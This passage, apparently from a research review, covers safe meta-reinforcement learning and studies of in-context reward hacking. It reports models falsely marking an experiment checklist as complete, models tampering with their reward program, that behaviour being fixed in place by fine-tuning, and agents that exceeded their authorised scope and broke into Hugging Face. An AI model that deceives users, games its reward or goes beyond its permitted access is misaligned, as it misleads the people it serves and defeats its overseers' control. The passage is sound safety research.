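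They also compared SCARED with two methods that change the weights during the test. A version of MAML with a penalty for costs did not become both safe and successful in any environment. The other, SafeMeta, earned more reward on the running tasks but did not reduce its violations. So further training is not always a better way to adapt than learning from context. However, neither method used the record of earlier episodes when choosing actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

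The researchers took care to make the test layouts different from those in training. They point out that new goal positions alone are a weak test. If the training goals were on the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals on the white squares, an agent could reach each test goal by combining what it had learned about neighbouring squares. They therefore placed obstacles according to

P(square) ∝ exp(−βd) in training and P(square) ∝ exp(βd) in the test,

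where d is the distance from the centre and β is a positive number. They prove that the overlap between the two distributions disappears as β grows without limit. For any finite β, though, every square can hold an obstacle in both, so the test layouts are unusual in training but not impossible.

SCARED receives its budget as an input at the start of each episode. The researchers tested budgets from 1 to 10 on the grid and from 10 to 50 for the vehicles. The highest cost in any episode closely followed the budget, so an operator could make the agent more cautious by entering a smaller number, without retraining it. This works because outer training varied the budget, so the agent had to learn to use it. Developers could prepare agents for other controls in the same way, by including an adjustable version of each control in the training tasks.

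However, SCARED gives an agent no incentive to avoid harms that the cost signal does not measure. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a cost signal and does not remove the danger from unmodelled hazards. They recommend combining it with human oversight and other safety measures.

### Reward hacking through feedback

Learning from feedback can also lead a model away from what its users want. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), four OpenAI models attempted tasks with badly designed rewards while their weights stayed fixed. After each attempt, the model saw its reward. If the reward was too low, the researchers asked the model to reflect on how to do better and then try again, with its earlier attempts still in its context.

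In one task, a user wants to know whether every item on the checklist for an expensive experiment is complete. Some items that the model was responsible for are not done. The model receives a reward of −1 for answering honestly and 1 for making the checklist look complete, which is a form of reward hacking.

GPT-4o mini never found the dishonest solution in 10,000 single attempts. With feedback and further attempts, it did so in 2 per cent of runs. For the other three models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent. More capable models found the dishonest solution more often and after fewer attempts.

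Something in the context must have made the behaviour more likely in GPT-4o mini, because retrying cannot explain the result. A model that shows no case of the behaviour in 10,000 independent attempts is unlikely to have a true rate above 0.03 per cent. At that rate, ten attempts would produce a case in about 0.3 per cent of runs.

It is less clear that the reward itself was responsible. The model received a low reward and a request to think about how to improve. After an honest answer, that request alone could suggest that honesty was not wanted. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not report runs with random or flipped rewards, which would show whether the models learned from the reward or responded to the request. Kwon and colleagues later used such runs to show that the reward's value has little effect on several models.

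The task also left no honest way to succeed. Complying could not serve a learner that pursued reward, so the fifth premise was true by design. The results therefore show what the models can do when only dishonesty earns a good reward, not how often they would choose it if honest work earned one too. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that Denison and colleagues, who designed the original tasks, found similar behaviour in a more realistic version in an earlier study. Some of the successful runs were also less deceptive than they look, because the model tried to carry out the missing items although the instructions said that it was too late.

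In the most serious task, the model could get a high reward only by tampering with the program that calculates its reward. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini did this in any run with feedback alone. All four models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since released much more capable ones, so these rates do not describe current systems.

### When discoveries enter the weights

McKee-Reid and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini work on four of the tasks in turn, and fine-tuned it on its high-reward attempts at each task before moving on to the next. In one version, the model had a single attempt at each problem, while in the other it had up to five, with feedback in its context. Both versions could generate the same total amount of text.

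After training on attempts with feedback, the model tampered with its reward in two of three runs, though very rarely. It did so in tests that gave it only one attempt and no feedback. After training on single attempts, it never tampered with its reward. The researchers had to stop two of the three single-attempt runs early because the model had produced fewer than ten successful examples for the next round.

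The experiment used only one model and three runs of each version, but it shows how inner and outer learning can interact. An inner learner may find a strategy that single attempts almost never reach. If outer training then rewards the successful attempts, the strategy can become part of the weights, and the model no longer needs the feedback that led to it. Ways around a new control could enter the weights the same way if developers train on a model's most successful runs without checking how it succeeded.

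In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported on a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test exceeded their authorised scope and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. To measure how much learning during the test contributes to such behaviour, researchers could run the same agents in a sealed copy of the environment, once with their full record and once with the record cleared after every failed attempt. If violations were equally common in both conditions, the agents would have brought the behaviour from training. If violations became common only as failures accumulated in the context, the agents would have learned the behaviour during the test.
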